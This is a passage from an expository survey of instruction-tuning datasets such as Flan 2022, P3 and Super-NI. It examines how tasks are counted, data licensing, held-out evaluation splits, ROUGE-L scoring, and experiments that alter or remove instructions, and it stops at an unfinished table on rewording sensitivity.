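Flan 2022 merges existing collections and adds hundreds of new templates. These vary in layout, including the position of the instruction and the marks that separate examples. Only some multiple-choice prompts list the options. Some prompts have no worked examples, while others have two, three or five. The reasoning data includes chain-of-thought examples, in which the answer comes with a step-by-step explanation.

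FLAN, P3 and Super-NI already contained inverted tasks, so Longpre and colleagues created new ones only for the remaining data. They added three inverted examples for every ten regular ones. In the dialogue data, the model receives the current turn of a conversation and writes what came before. In the programming data, it receives a program and writes the problem it solves. A chain-of-thought example consists of a question, an answer and an explanation, so it can yield several inverted tasks. In one, the model receives the explanation and writes the question and answer.

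xP3 extended the approach beyond English, the only language in P3. PromptSource had already helped with multilingual work before this. Bach and colleagues describe a project that tested a model trained on 30 languages, using P3's English templates both directly and as a basis for human or machine translation.

OPT-IML Bench drew on much the same material as Flan 2022. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 2,067 of its 2,207 tasks (about 94%) are also in Flan 2022, and that it contains nearly everything in Flan 2022 in some format. They couldn't compare OPT-IML Bench with Flan 2022 in detail because its developers had not released their templates, processing or mixture. The two collections weight their sources differently. In OPT-IML Bench, FLAN supplies 20% of the training mixture and P3 supplies 45%. In Flan 2022, FLAN and some new dialogue and programming tasks supply 46%, and P3 supplies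 28%. Super-NI supplies 25% of both.

### Why the task counts are not comparable

Super-NI accounts for 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks in Flan 2022, or 85%, but only a quarter of the training mixture. FLAN and a few additions have the largest weight, although FLAN contributes only 62 tasks. The inclusion of so much of Super-NI also affects the use of Super-NI as a test, which a later section covers.

Much of the difference comes from different ways of counting tasks. Wei and colleagues counted each dataset once, even when some of its ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a review instead of judging one. Under Super-NI's rules, those would be two tasks.

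The total for OPT-IML Bench also counts a dataset twice if it appears in two source collections, because its makers did not remove duplicates across them. Longpre and colleagues conclude that, under a shared definition of a task, OPT-IML Bench isn't significantly more diverse than Flan 2022, despite its higher total. They call all such counts estimates, and their paper gives 1,873 tasks for Flan 2022 in one place and 1,836 elsewhere.

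The number of examples is no better a measure of variety. xP3 has more than five times as many examples as Flan 2022 but the fewest tasks of the three. Under most definitions, translating material into another language would add examples without adding a new kind of task.

### Licenses and provenance

Merging collections also makes it harder to establish who owns the data and how others may use it, because each source dataset can have its own terms. Wei and colleagues chose datasets that anyone could download, but public availability doesn't give people permission to use them for every purpose.

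SNLI shows how this information can get lost. TensorFlow's catalogue, which loads the dataset from Hugging Face, lists it with "No known license". The catalogue has no license on record, but SNLI may still have one. The owners' page, Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, presents the dataset as a resource for developing language-processing models of any kind, but a company deciding whether it may train a commercial product on SNLI would still need the actual terms.

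The licenses on code and models don't settle how the data is licensed either. Google Research's *The FLAN Instruction Tuning Repository* contains code that generates both FLAN and Flan 2022, but a license for that code wouldn't necessarily cover the datasets it processes. Tay reports in *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2* that Google released Flan-T5 and a larger model trained on Flan data under the Apache license, which allows commercial use of the models but doesn't cover the examples used to train them.

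For each template in P3, contributors to PromptSource are asked for a reference to the paper it came from, if there is one, and for details such as the valid answers and suitable metrics. Bach and colleagues don't list the source dataset's license among these details. Users of a merged collection who need to know the license terms therefore have to trace each dataset back through the collections and catalogues to its original owner.

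## Experiments that test models on held-out tasks

The main evidence that these collections teach models to follow instructions comes from tests of cross-task generalization in 2021 and 2022. The results depend heavily on which tasks researchers held out and how they scored the answers.

### What each split leaves in training

Mishra and colleagues split the 61 tasks of Natural Instructions in four ways. For the random split, they drew two test tasks from each of six categories, choosing only from tasks that a program could score fairly reliably, which left 49 tasks for training. The other three splits hold out a single task, dataset or category. The table compares these with the splits for the later collections.

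| Split | Held out | Related material left in training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, one task | Writing QASC questions | The other QASC tasks and 12 other question-writing tasks |
| Natural Instructions, random | 12 tasks, two per category | Tasks of every category except verification, which has only two tasks; often from the same dataset |
| Natural Instructions, one dataset | All seven QASC tasks | The same kinds of task from other datasets |
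| Natural Instructions, one category | All 13 question-writing tasks | Other tasks from the same datasets |
| Super-NI | 12 categories with 154 tasks | Neighboring categories, from other datasets |
| FLAN | One cluster and any cluster close to it | The remaining clusters |
| T0 | Four types of task at once | Paraphrase detection and question answering |

The random split is lenient because it can test a model on tasks very similar to those it trained on. MC-TACO supplied five of the 13 question-writing tasks, one for each kind of question about time. If the split selects one of these for testing, at least three of the other four stay in training. A model that has practiced writing questions about how often events happen has little more to learn to write questions about how long they last.

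Holding out a category is much stricter, but the remaining tasks can still contain examples of the output being tested. When all question-writing tasks are held out, the model still trains on answering questions from the same datasets, so its inputs include many examples of the kind of question it must write in the test.

FLAN's split closes most of this gap. To test one cluster of tasks, Wei and colleagues trained a separate model on the other clusters, leaving out related ones. For example, before testing reading comprehension with common sense, they dropped both reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning from the training data. T0 is a single model trained without four types of task: natural language inference, coreference resolution, sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences).

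Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase data before testing inference, while T0's creators kept it. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* explains that paraphrases must entail each other, while inference requires entailment in only one direction. One of T0's creators also read through two inference datasets and found almost no entailment examples that were paraphrases. The team was less confident about question answering, since some of those datasets contain questions that amount to coreference resolution.

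For Super-NI, Wang and colleagues built a standard test set from 12 categories they chose by hand: textual entailment (another name for natural language inference), cause-effect classification, coreference resolution, dialogue act recognition, answerability classification, word analogy, overlap extraction, keyword tagging, question rewriting, title generation, data-to-text and grammar correction. These categories contain 119 English tasks and 35 in other languages. The test set includes at most 100 instances per task, for a total of 15,310.

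Super-NaturalInstructions also removes every training task that shares a source dataset with a test task. For example, two QASC tasks are in the test set, so the other QASC tasks can't be used for training. This leaves 757 training tasks for the English test and 1,271 for the other languages. The task categories are narrow, however. Question rewriting is in the test set but question generation is not, so a model can still be trained to write questions from other datasets.

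*Toward Zero-Shot Instruction Following* (2023) counts 921 English training tasks, every English task outside the test set. So the same-source rule removed 164 of them, leaving 757. The test would be easier for a model trained on all 921 than for one trained on the 757, even though both results would be called Super-NI scores.

### How ROUGE-L scores an answer

The test tasks require models to produce labels, titles, questions and corrected sentences. To score all of these with one measure, Mishra et al. and Wang et al. chose ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for evaluating summaries.

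Suppose the reference answer has m words and the model's output has n words. Let L be the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Other words may come in between. Precision P is the share of the output that belongs to this sequence, and recall R is the share of the reference that does:

P = L / n

R = L / m

ROUGE-L = 100 × 2PR / (P + R) = 100 × 2L / (m + n)

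This is the common form, which gives precision and recall equal weight. If a task has several accepted outputs, scorers normally use the one that matches best.

The table shows two outputs scored by hand, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The first task is to clean up a question that the speaker changes partway through: "When did Maududi exert the least impact no where did he exert?" The output is wrong, and Super-NI gives it as a negative example. The second task is to write a title for an article, and its output is invented but reasonable.

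| | Wrong output | Acceptable output |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Where did Maududi exert the least impact? | Hillary Clinton calls for gun control after Las Vegas shooting |
| Output | When did Maududi exert the least impact? | After Las Vegas, Clinton urges tougher firearm laws |
| Words in reference (m) | 7 | 10 |
| Words in output (n) | 7 | 8 |
| Longest shared sequence (L) | 6: "did Maududi exert the least impact" | 3: "after Las Vegas" |
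| Precision | 6/7 | 3/8 |
| Recall | 6/7 | 3/10 |
| ROUGE-L | 85.7 | 33.3 |

The wrong output misses the only word that mattered but still scores 85.7. The title scores 33.3 because it uses different words in a different order. A model that copied the garbled question unchanged would score 63.2, because its 12-word output would share 6 words with the 7-word reference.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that copying the input can score well on rewriting and error correction tasks. But across the whole English test, always copying the input scores 14.2.

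### Writing an answer or ranking the options

On classification tasks with one-word answers, ROUGE-L and exact match give one-word outputs the same score, but they can differ when a model adds words. If the reference is "cause", both measures score "cause" as 100 and "effect" as 0. "The answer is cause" shares one word with the reference, so its ROUGE-L score is 100 × 2 / (1 + 4), or 40, while its exact-match score is 0.

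The T0 paper avoids this problem on multiple-choice questions by counting the most probable of the permitted options as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one. If the correct answer is "cause", a model that gives it slightly more probability than "effect" gets full marks, even if it would have written something else. Ranking also guarantees a valid answer, so a model with no ability at the task scores about 50% when there are two options.

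Wang and colleagues required models to write the answer in full and made no task-specific assumptions, which they considered a more realistic measure of generalization to unseen tasks. The test therefore measures both whether a model can work out the answer and whether it can express it in the form the dataset uses.

A ranking accuracy of 60% and a ROUGE-L score of 60 are not comparable, even on the same dataset. *MUFFIN* (2023), which introduces another training set for instruction following, reports both ranking accuracy and exact match for some of its tests. *Toward Zero-Shot Instruction Following* reports exact match for Super-NI's classification tasks, and ROUGE-L for its generation tasks and for all tasks combined.

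Wang and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with accuracy for several models on the types of task that usually count as classification, and found a correlation of 0.970. ROUGE-L is therefore a reasonable stand-in for accuracy on such tasks. *REFINE-AF* (2025) describes Super-NI as skewed toward classification, so these tasks make up a good part of the test.

### The human check behind the metric

The evidence for using ROUGE-L on tasks with longer answers comes from a comparison with human judgment. Wang and colleagues picked 60 of the 119 English test tasks at random and took 10 instances from each. For each instance, a crowdworker saw the model's output beside the reference answer and chose the better one or called it a tie. The model got a point if the crowdworker chose its output or called a tie.

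In human evaluation, the best model, Tk-Instruct, matched or beat the reference 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.998 between the human scores of several systems and their ROUGE-L scores.

Later researchers have relied on this figure. *Tuna* (2023), which trains models on feedback from stronger ones, cites it as the reason for scoring all 119 tasks with ROUGE-L. But the correlation is between averages, with one point for each system. If the systems differ widely in quality, almost any sensible measure will produce a similar order. Errors on single tasks can also cancel out, as in this example with invented numbers:

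| | Rewriting, raters | Rewriting, ROUGE-L | Titles, raters | Titles, ROUGE-L | Average, raters | Average, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| System B | 50 | 55 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 60 |

The averages match exactly, but ROUGE-L ranks system A first on rewriting, where the raters clearly preferred system B. It also scores system A 30 points too low on titles.

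There are too few human ratings to show how well ROUGE-L matches human judgment on individual tasks. Each instance had one rater, and each task had 10 instances per system. If the true share of good outputs is 77%, an estimate from 10 judgments has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With all 600 judgments, the standard error falls below 2 points. The human evaluation therefore supports using ROUGE-L to rank clearly different systems on the whole test, but gives much less support to a claim that one model is better at a single task, such as grammar correction, or to a ranking of two models a point apart.

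Some later evaluations did not use a reference answer. For *MUFFIN*, volunteers saw the instruction, the input and an output from an unnamed model, and decided whether the output was a correct response. They rated 200 instances from each of four benchmarks. Without a reference, they had no reason to favor an output for resembling one. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) also recommends human evaluation, because instructions often contain constraints that a measure of word overlap can't check.

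### Results on Natural Instructions

Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a pretrained model with 140 million parameters, on the training tasks. They compared it with davinci-instruct, a version of GPT-3 that has over a thousand times as many parameters and that they couldn't train themselves. They also trained BART without instructions, giving it only the inputs. All scores are ROUGE-L.

| Model | Random split | Question writing held out | QASC held out | QASC question writing held out |
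|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no instructions | 13 | 6 | 37 | 20 |
| BART, full instructions | 32 | 17 | 51 | 56 |
| GPT-3, full instructions | 24 | 33 | 22 | 33 |

BART scored higher with instructions than without them under every split. This is a fairly well-controlled test of what instructions add, because the model and the training tasks were the same in both cases. But without instructions, BART had no description of the new tasks, so a low score was almost inevitable.

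On the random split, instructions raised BART's score from 0 to 52 on classification and from 6 to 25 on writing answers, but it stayed at 7 on verification tasks. Mishra and colleagues suspected that verification tasks were harder for BART partly because they differed so much from the rest of the collection.

How strictly tasks are held out seems to affect scores a great deal. BART scored 56 on writing QASC questions after training on 12 other question-writing tasks, but only 17 across the whole question-writing category after training on none of its tasks. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, since the first score covers one task and the second covers 13.

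For comparison, Mishra and colleagues trained a separate BART model on the labeled data for each task. These models scored 66 on average, which the researchers treated as a loose upper bound. On the random split, BART scored less than half that when given instructions.

The comparison with GPT-3 attracted attention because the much smaller model won, 32 to 24, but GPT-3 led 33 to 17 when the question-writing category was held out. The researchers had also kept a default setting that stopped GPT-3 after 16 tokens. One Winogrande task in the collection requires a question of 15 to 30 words, which would usually take more than 16 tokens.

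A further experiment reversed the main result. Mishra and colleagues removed the negative examples from the full instructions and ran the random split again:

| Model | With negative examples | Without negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-3 | 24 | 44 |

Without the negative examples, GPT-3 gained 20 points and BART gained 3, which turned BART's 8-point lead into a 9-point deficit. GPT-3 probably gained more because BART had seen negative examples throughout its training and had learned to handle them to some extent. GPT-3 first saw prompts in this format during the test and may have imitated the bad outputs along with the good ones. The paper's summary of its results still uses the version with negative examples, in which BART scores higher.

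The same two models tested on the same tasks can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the layout. Since people normally choose the prompt that works best for a model, 44 is arguably the fairer figure for GPT-3. A later section covers the effects of the other parts of an instruction.

### Results on Super-NI

Wang and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct on Super-NI's training tasks, starting from Google's T5 model with 11 billion parameters. They also trained a multilingual version, mTk-Instruct, with 13 billion parameters. They gave every model the task definition and two positive examples, which they had found to be the most effective parts of the instructions, so these are few-shot results.

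They compared these models with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human preferences. They also included two baselines without a language model. One copies the input, and the other copies the output of a random worked example. All scores are ROUGE-L.

| Method | English (119 tasks) | Other languages (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 14.2 | 5.4 |
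| Copying an example's output | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5 before instruction tuning | 30.2 | – |
| T0 | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| mTk-Instruct | 57.1 | 66.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 | – |
| Supervised training (estimated upper bound) | 74.3 | 94.0 |

The supervised model is a T5 or multilingual T5 model trained on 1,000 instances of each test task. On the English tasks, Tk-Instruct closed 73% of the gap between the score from copying an example and the supervised model's score. InstructGPT closed 52%, GPT-3 36% and T0 8%.

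Copying an example's output scores as high as 28.5 because many tasks have only a few possible labels. Wang and colleagues balanced the labels in the test, so on a task with two labels, the copied label is right about half the time. A model that scores 30 on this test is therefore only slightly better than copying.

This effect is extreme in the other languages. Going by the dataset names in Wang and colleagues' task list, about 30 of the 35 tasks are cause-effect classification, most of them translated versions of one dataset. The output is "cause" or "effect", so random guessing would score around 50. GPT-3's 51.3 is one point above copying, and InstructGPT's 52.8 is two and a half points above it. Neither score is good evidence that the model understood these tasks. mTk-Instruct's 66.1 is only about a third of the way from copying to the supervised result. The multilingual score mostly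 measures one skill in many languages, so it is weak evidence of how well a model follows varied instructions in them.

Sampling error is a minor concern for the English tasks. To save money, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on 20 instances per task instead of 100. That still makes 2,380 instances, which would put the standard error at about one point at most, far less than the 9.9-point difference between Tk-Instruct and InstructGPT.

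These results are from May 2022, and the models tested are now obsolete. A later section covers whether the test tasks are still unseen for newer models.

### Results for FLAN and T0

Wei and colleagues tested the 137-billion-parameter FLAN model zero-shot, holding out each cluster in turn. They found that it beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10.

For each dataset, the count of 20 uses the template that worked best on a small set of labeled examples. The test is therefore not fully zero-shot, because someone with a new task would have no such examples. On CommitmentBank, for example, FLAN's accuracy averaged 64.1% across templates and was 83.9% with the best one. That dataset has only 56 validation examples, so one more correct answer adds nearly two points.

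T0's creators rejected this kind of selection for the same reason and reported the median across all their prompts. T0, with 11 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. It did worse on Winogrande and on HellaSwag, where models complete passages.

Comparing T0 with the T5 model it started from controls for size and pretraining. The table shows accuracy on some of the datasets, with FLAN's average across templates for reference.

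| Dataset | Type of task | Chance | T5 before training on P3 | T0 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Inference | 50% | 51.8% | 81.2% | 78.3% |
| CommitmentBank | Inference | 33.3% | 33.9% | 78.6% | 64.1% |
| ANLI, round 1 | Inference | 33.3% | 32.9% | 44.7% | 47.7% |
| StoryCloze | Sentence completion | 50% | 48.9% | 94.7% | 92.2% |
| HellaSwag | Sentence completion | 25% | 27.7% | 33.7% | 56.4% |
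| Winogrande | Coreference | 50% | 50.7% | 60.5% | 67.3% |

T5 was near chance on all six before training. T0's gains on RTE, CommitmentBank and StoryCloze are too large to be luck, and T0 had not trained on any inference or sentence-completion datasets, so these results support the claim that it generalizes to unseen tasks. The claim somewhat overstates the results on ANLI, where T0 scored only about 11 points above chance, and on word sense disambiguation, where it scored 57.2% and chance is 50%.

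FLAN has similar strengths and weaknesses. Compared with the same model before instruction tuning, it did much better at inference, question answering and translation, but improved on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets. In many of these tasks, the model has to finish a sentence, which a pretrained model already does without being told, so Wei and colleagues concluded that instructions are largely redundant for such tasks.

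T0's creators tested this explanation on the two datasets where T0 had lost to GPT-3. When they removed the instructions from the prompts, T0's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, about the same as FLAN's, but its accuracy on Winogrande hardly changed. At least for HellaSwag, the low score came from the prompt's wording, not from an inability to choose a sensible ending.

### How much of the gap is format?

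Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT is the best-known result from Super-NI, but Tk-Instruct's training gave it an advantage. It had trained on 757 tasks laid out exactly like the test tasks, with a line marked "Definition", numbered examples, and a closing request to complete the next one. It had also learned the answer styles common in such datasets, such as a bare label or a short phrase. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not train InstructGPT on this layout.

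T0's result on Super-NI shows how much an unfamiliar format can lower a model's score. T0 had done fairly well on entailment and coreference in its own tests, and Super-NI's test set includes both, but there it scored 32.3, two points above T5 without instruction tuning. The RTE dataset appears in both evaluations. In one of P3's inference templates, a program ranks the possible answers "yes", "maybe" and "no". In Super-NI's version, the model must write "1" if the second sentence follows from the first and "0" if it doesn't, so a model that judged every pair correctly would still score zero if it wrote "yes" and "no". Wang and colleagues suspected that T0 did badly because its training prompts were so different in style.

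Other experiments from the same papers indicate how large format effects can be. In each row, the model and underlying task stay the same.

| Model and test | Change to the prompt | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on Natural Instructions | Remove the negative examples | 24 | 44 |
| T0 on HellaSwag | Remove the instruction | 33.7% | 57.9% |
| FLAN on CommitmentBank | Use the best template instead of the average | 64.1% | 83.9% |
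| GPT-3 on RTE | Replace its published prompt with nine from P3 | 58.8% | 53.0% (median) |

Three of these changes moved the score by about 20 points or more, twice the 9.9-point gap between Tk-Instruct and InstructGPT. The scales differ, though, and a change on one dataset is usually larger than a change in an average over 119 tasks. Only the first row averages over a varied set of tasks. Still, format could plausibly account for several of the 9.9 points, and these results don't rule out that it accounts for all of them.

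There are also reasons to think that it doesn't. The prompt included two worked examples showing the expected form of the answer, and GPT-3 models were already known for imitating examples. In a task with the labels "1" and "0", InstructGPT could see the labels in use. T0 may not have learned to use worked examples, because its training prompts contained none. The human ratings also support this view. Raters could give credit for a good answer in an unexpected form, yet they scored the systems much as ROUGE-L did. However, they could see the reference answer and may have treated its form as part of the task.

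InstructGPT may also have had an advantage, because its training data may have overlapped with the test tasks. OpenAI had not released that data, so Wang and colleagues couldn't check. Any overlap would make the true gap larger than 9.9 points.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving both models the same tasks in several layouts that neither had trained on, and judging the answers by their meaning. If Tk-Instruct kept its lead, format would be a poor explanation for it. The original comparison used only the benchmark's own layout. It supports the narrower claim that, in 2022, training on 757 tasks in a given format prepared a model for new tasks in that format better than InstructGPT's training did, even though the model had a sixteenth of InstructGPT's parameters.

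## Experiments that change or remove the instructions

A model can do well on a held-out task without using its instruction, because the input often makes the task clear and a worked example shows what an answer should look like. To find out what the instruction contributes, researchers change or remove it and keep the tasks the same.

Researchers can remove task definitions from both training and testing to learn whether a model could do the tasks without them, or only at test time to learn whether a model trained with definitions relies on them. A model might rely on definitions even if it could have learned to do the tasks without them, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating the two questions as one.

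### Training without instructions

Instruction tuning might help only because the model trains on many tasks, regardless of the instructions. Wei and colleagues tested this by retraining their 137-billion-parameter model in two ways. The first used no templates, so a translation example had only "The dog runs." as its input and the French translation as its answer. The second began each input with the name of the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The table shows zero-shot scores on four held-out task clusters.

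| Training prompt | Test prompt | Inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| No template | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

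Without templates, the average fell by 17.9 points. Before instruction tuning, the same model averaged about 38.5 on these clusters, so training without instructions seems to have brought no benefit. The comparison is rough because the untuned model received prompts written for GPT-3.

Names recovered about half of the loss. The inference score of 60.2 is higher than FLAN's 56.2, but the difference comes entirely from an accuracy of 83.9% on CommitmentBank, a very small dataset. With FLAN's average of 64.1% on that dataset, the inference score would also be 56.2.

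Part of the loss could come from unfamiliar prompts, since the model trained without templates saw no instructions until the test. The last row avoids that problem and is still 8 points below FLAN. But a name such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French" is a short description of the task. The experiment is good evidence that the prompt must distinguish between tasks during training, but weaker evidence that a model needs a detailed description.

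### Which parts of an instruction help

Mishra and colleagues tested the fields of their schema one at a time. They trained BART on the random split of Natural Instructions, starting from the one-line prompt and adding other fields. All scores are ROUGE-L.

| Instruction | Classification | Writing questions | Modifying text | Writing answers | Writing wrong answers | Verification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
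| Prompt only | 7 | 27 | 34 | 22 | 22 | 9 | 20 |
| + definition | 50 | 35 | 36 | 24 | 25 | 7 | 30 |
| + things to avoid | 4 | 33 | 58 | 24 | 24 | 9 | 25 |
| + emphasis and caution | 16 | 38 | 49 | 23 | 26 | 3 | 26 |
| + positive examples | 14 | 53 | 17 | 22 | 25 | 7 | 23 |
| + definition and positive examples | 56 | 51 | 37 | 23 | 25 | 6 | 33 |

The definition raised the classification score from 7 to 50 but didn't help with verification. Positive examples nearly doubled the score for writing questions but halved it for modifying text. The "things to avoid" field helped most with modifying text. Similarly, when Mishra and colleagues asked people which fields they found useful, people said a classification task was unclear without its definition and the things to avoid were critical for modifying text.

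Each category has only two test tasks, so a single odd task could produce some of these differences. The jump in classification could come from the definition's explanation of how to choose between labels or from its list of them. Definitions usually include that list, and a model that doesn't know the permitted labels can hardly score at all. This table can't separate the two effects.

### The grid of training and test instructions

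In a larger experiment on Super-NI, Wang and colleagues trained a separate 3-billion-parameter T5 model on each of ten kinds of instruction and tested every model on all ten. The table shows four of these kinds. Each row is one model, and each column is one kind of test prompt. A task ID is a short string with the dataset's name and the task category.

| Trained on | Task ID | Definition | Two examples | Definition and two examples |
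|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task ID | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 12.7 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 12.4 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

Models trained on only one element performed poorly when given the other. The definition-only model's score fell from 45.0 to 36.4 when it received two examples instead, and the two-example model's score fell from 49.3 to 22.4 when it received a definition. The model trained on both did nearly as well with either element as the model trained only on that element.

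The bottom row also shows that this model used the definitions, because removing them at test time lowered its score by 5.3 points. A model trained without definitions scored about the same on examples alone (49.3), so definitions added about 5 points when two examples were present. Adding two examples to a definition raised the score more, by 9.3 points.

Some ability to use a definition seems to come from pretraining. The two-example model was instruction-tuned without definitions, yet it gained 3 points when given one alongside the examples. The task-ID model scored 12 points higher with definitions than with the IDs it was tuned on, though its score of 33.3 is only about 5 points above the score for copying an example's output.

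Other additions made little difference. Adding two negative examples left the score at 54.3, although negative examples had greatly reduced GPT-3's performance on Natural Instructions. Adding explanations lowered the score to 52.6, and using four positive examples instead of two gave 53.5.

### Misleading and irrelevant prompts

If a model follows instructions, a wrong instruction should lead to wrong answers. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested this mainly on the inference dataset RTE. They wrote more than 30 templates in five groups:

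| Group | Example of the text added to the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | Nothing |

The correct output was "yes" if the second sentence followed from the first and "no" otherwise, whatever the template asked. Webson and Pavlick trained several models, including ALBERT (235 million parameters) and versions of T5 and T0 (up to 11 billion), on 4 to 256 examples in each template. For GPT-3, they put 16 examples in the prompt instead.

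With these examples available, every model did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. For GPT-3, only the null templates made a practical difference. T0 did worse with extremely misleading templates and ALBERT with moderately misleading ones.

The zero-shot results are more relevant to instruction tuning, because the model has no examples to learn the task from. Only T0 and its variants scored well above chance. The 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, which was trained on more datasets than the standard T0, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other group of templates.

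Even so, T0++ reached 78% accuracy on RTE when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered the question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

The answer words mattered more than the templates. Swapping "yes" and "no" in ALBERT's 32 training examples lowered its median accuracy by 22.2 points. T0 learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper question with the answers "cat" and "dog".

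Webson and Pavlick reject the explanation that the models simply ignored the templates, because performance differed between the groups of templates and was usually far worse with null templates than with the rest. People might behave in the same way as the models, since a person who sees two sentences and has to answer "yes" or "no" could well guess what the task is.

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that people also ignore irrelevant instructions and do well on the underlying task. This weakens part of Webson and Pavlick's argument, because they had found it hard to imagine a person matching the 72% that T0++ scored when a remark about Middle English replaced the instruction. But people faithfully followed misleading instructions, while models did not, so T0++'s result on the grammar question is still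 good evidence that it was not following the instruction.

### Replacing definitions with lists of labels

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied the question on Super-NI. They trained T5, this time with 770 million parameters, in the same way as Tk-Instruct and tested it on the 119 English tasks. For classification tasks, they cut each definition down to a list of the permitted labels. For most other tasks, they removed the definition. They kept two worked examples in the prompt.

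The model did almost as well with these simplified definitions as with the originals, on both classification and generation tasks. This held whether it was trained on 10 instances per task or 800.

In a second experiment, they kept the definition and replaced the one worked example with a false one, using Super-NI's negative examples. With up to 50 training instances per task, a model trained on false examples did almost as well as one trained on correct examples when both were given correct examples at test time. At 200, training on correct examples gave a slight advantage. The manipulation may be imperfect, because some of Super-NI's negative examples are wrong only in format.

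False examples at test time lowered every model's score, mostly on analogy tasks. In those tasks, the example shows which relation to apply, so the models must have made some use of its content.

Kung and Peng attribute much of the gain from instruction tuning to learning the output format and the set of labels. In their tests, a program that picked a permitted label at random got 42.6% of classification answers exactly right. The model got 43% after training on one instance per task, up from 12.8% before training.

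Since a correct answer must be one of the permitted labels, the score has two factors:

exact match = share of valid labels × accuracy among valid labels

The last column of this table divides the second by the first.

| Model | Valid labels | Exact match | Accuracy among valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 before instruction tuning | 27% | 12.8% | 47% |
| T5, one instance per task | 97% | 43% | 44% |
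| Tk-Instruct, ten instances per task | 96.2% | 44.3% | 46% |
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% | 53% |
| Random choice of label | 100% | 42.6% | 43% |

The first round of training more than tripled the share of valid answers, but valid answers were no more accurate than before. The untuned model may have given valid labels mostly on easier tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, almost all the early gain seems to come from answering in the right form.

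The same effect explains much of T0's poor result on Super-NI. When Kung and Peng forced T0 to choose a permitted label, its classification accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, while Tk-Instruct reached only 47.1% under the same rule. T0's overall ROUGE-L rose from 32.3 to 40.7. This Tk-Instruct was a small model with little training, so the result doesn't establish that T0's training was better, but it does show that the original comparison greatly understated T0's ability.

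### Limits of the format explanation

Learning the format can't account for everything. With 200 training instances per task, the T5 model reached 52%, well above random choice. Kung and Peng also trained LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, using a definition and one example:

| Model | How the definition changed | Classification, original → simplified | Generation, original → simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
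| LLaMA, trained on Super-NI | In training and testing | 59.2 → 56.6 | 48.8 → 45.8 |
| Alpaca, trained on Super-NI | In training and testing | 59.3 → 56.2 | 48.7 → 45.7 |
| Alpaca, no training on Super-NI | In testing only | 45.1 → 41.7 | 44.4 → 34.8 |

Classification scores are exact match and generation scores are ROUGE-L. With only a list of labels as the task definition, LLaMA scored 14 points above random choice, so the labels, the example and the input must have given it some information about the task. A list such as "entailment, contradiction, neutral" practically identifies the task, so the simplified definitions contain more meaning than Kung and Peng's description suggests.

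The last row is the only one in which the definition changed at test time alone. Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained on varied instructions and responses, lost 9.6 points on generation tasks without definitions. It apparently relied on them, especially when there was no list of labels to use instead. The other rows show that a model can learn to do almost as well without definitions, but a model trained with them may still rely on them. Wang and colleagues' grid also suggests this, since their model lost 5.3 points when the definitions were removed.

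Kung and Peng's results are also limited by model size. They did most of their work on a model with 770 million parameters and tested nothing above 7 billion. They acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, and that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some extent. Wei and colleagues, whose model was almost 180 times larger than Kung and Peng's main model, found a much bigger effect from removing instructions. But they tested zero-shot, so their model had no worked examples.

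The results are good evidence that a high score on Super-NI didn't require close reading of the definitions. But all the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't establish how closely models from 2025 or 2026 read them.

### Rewording an instruction

A model that understands an instruction should also give similar answers when someone words it differently. FLAN's sensitivity to wording varied widely between datasets. The table shows the average and standard deviation of its accuracy across templates.

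| Dataset | Task | Zero-shot | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
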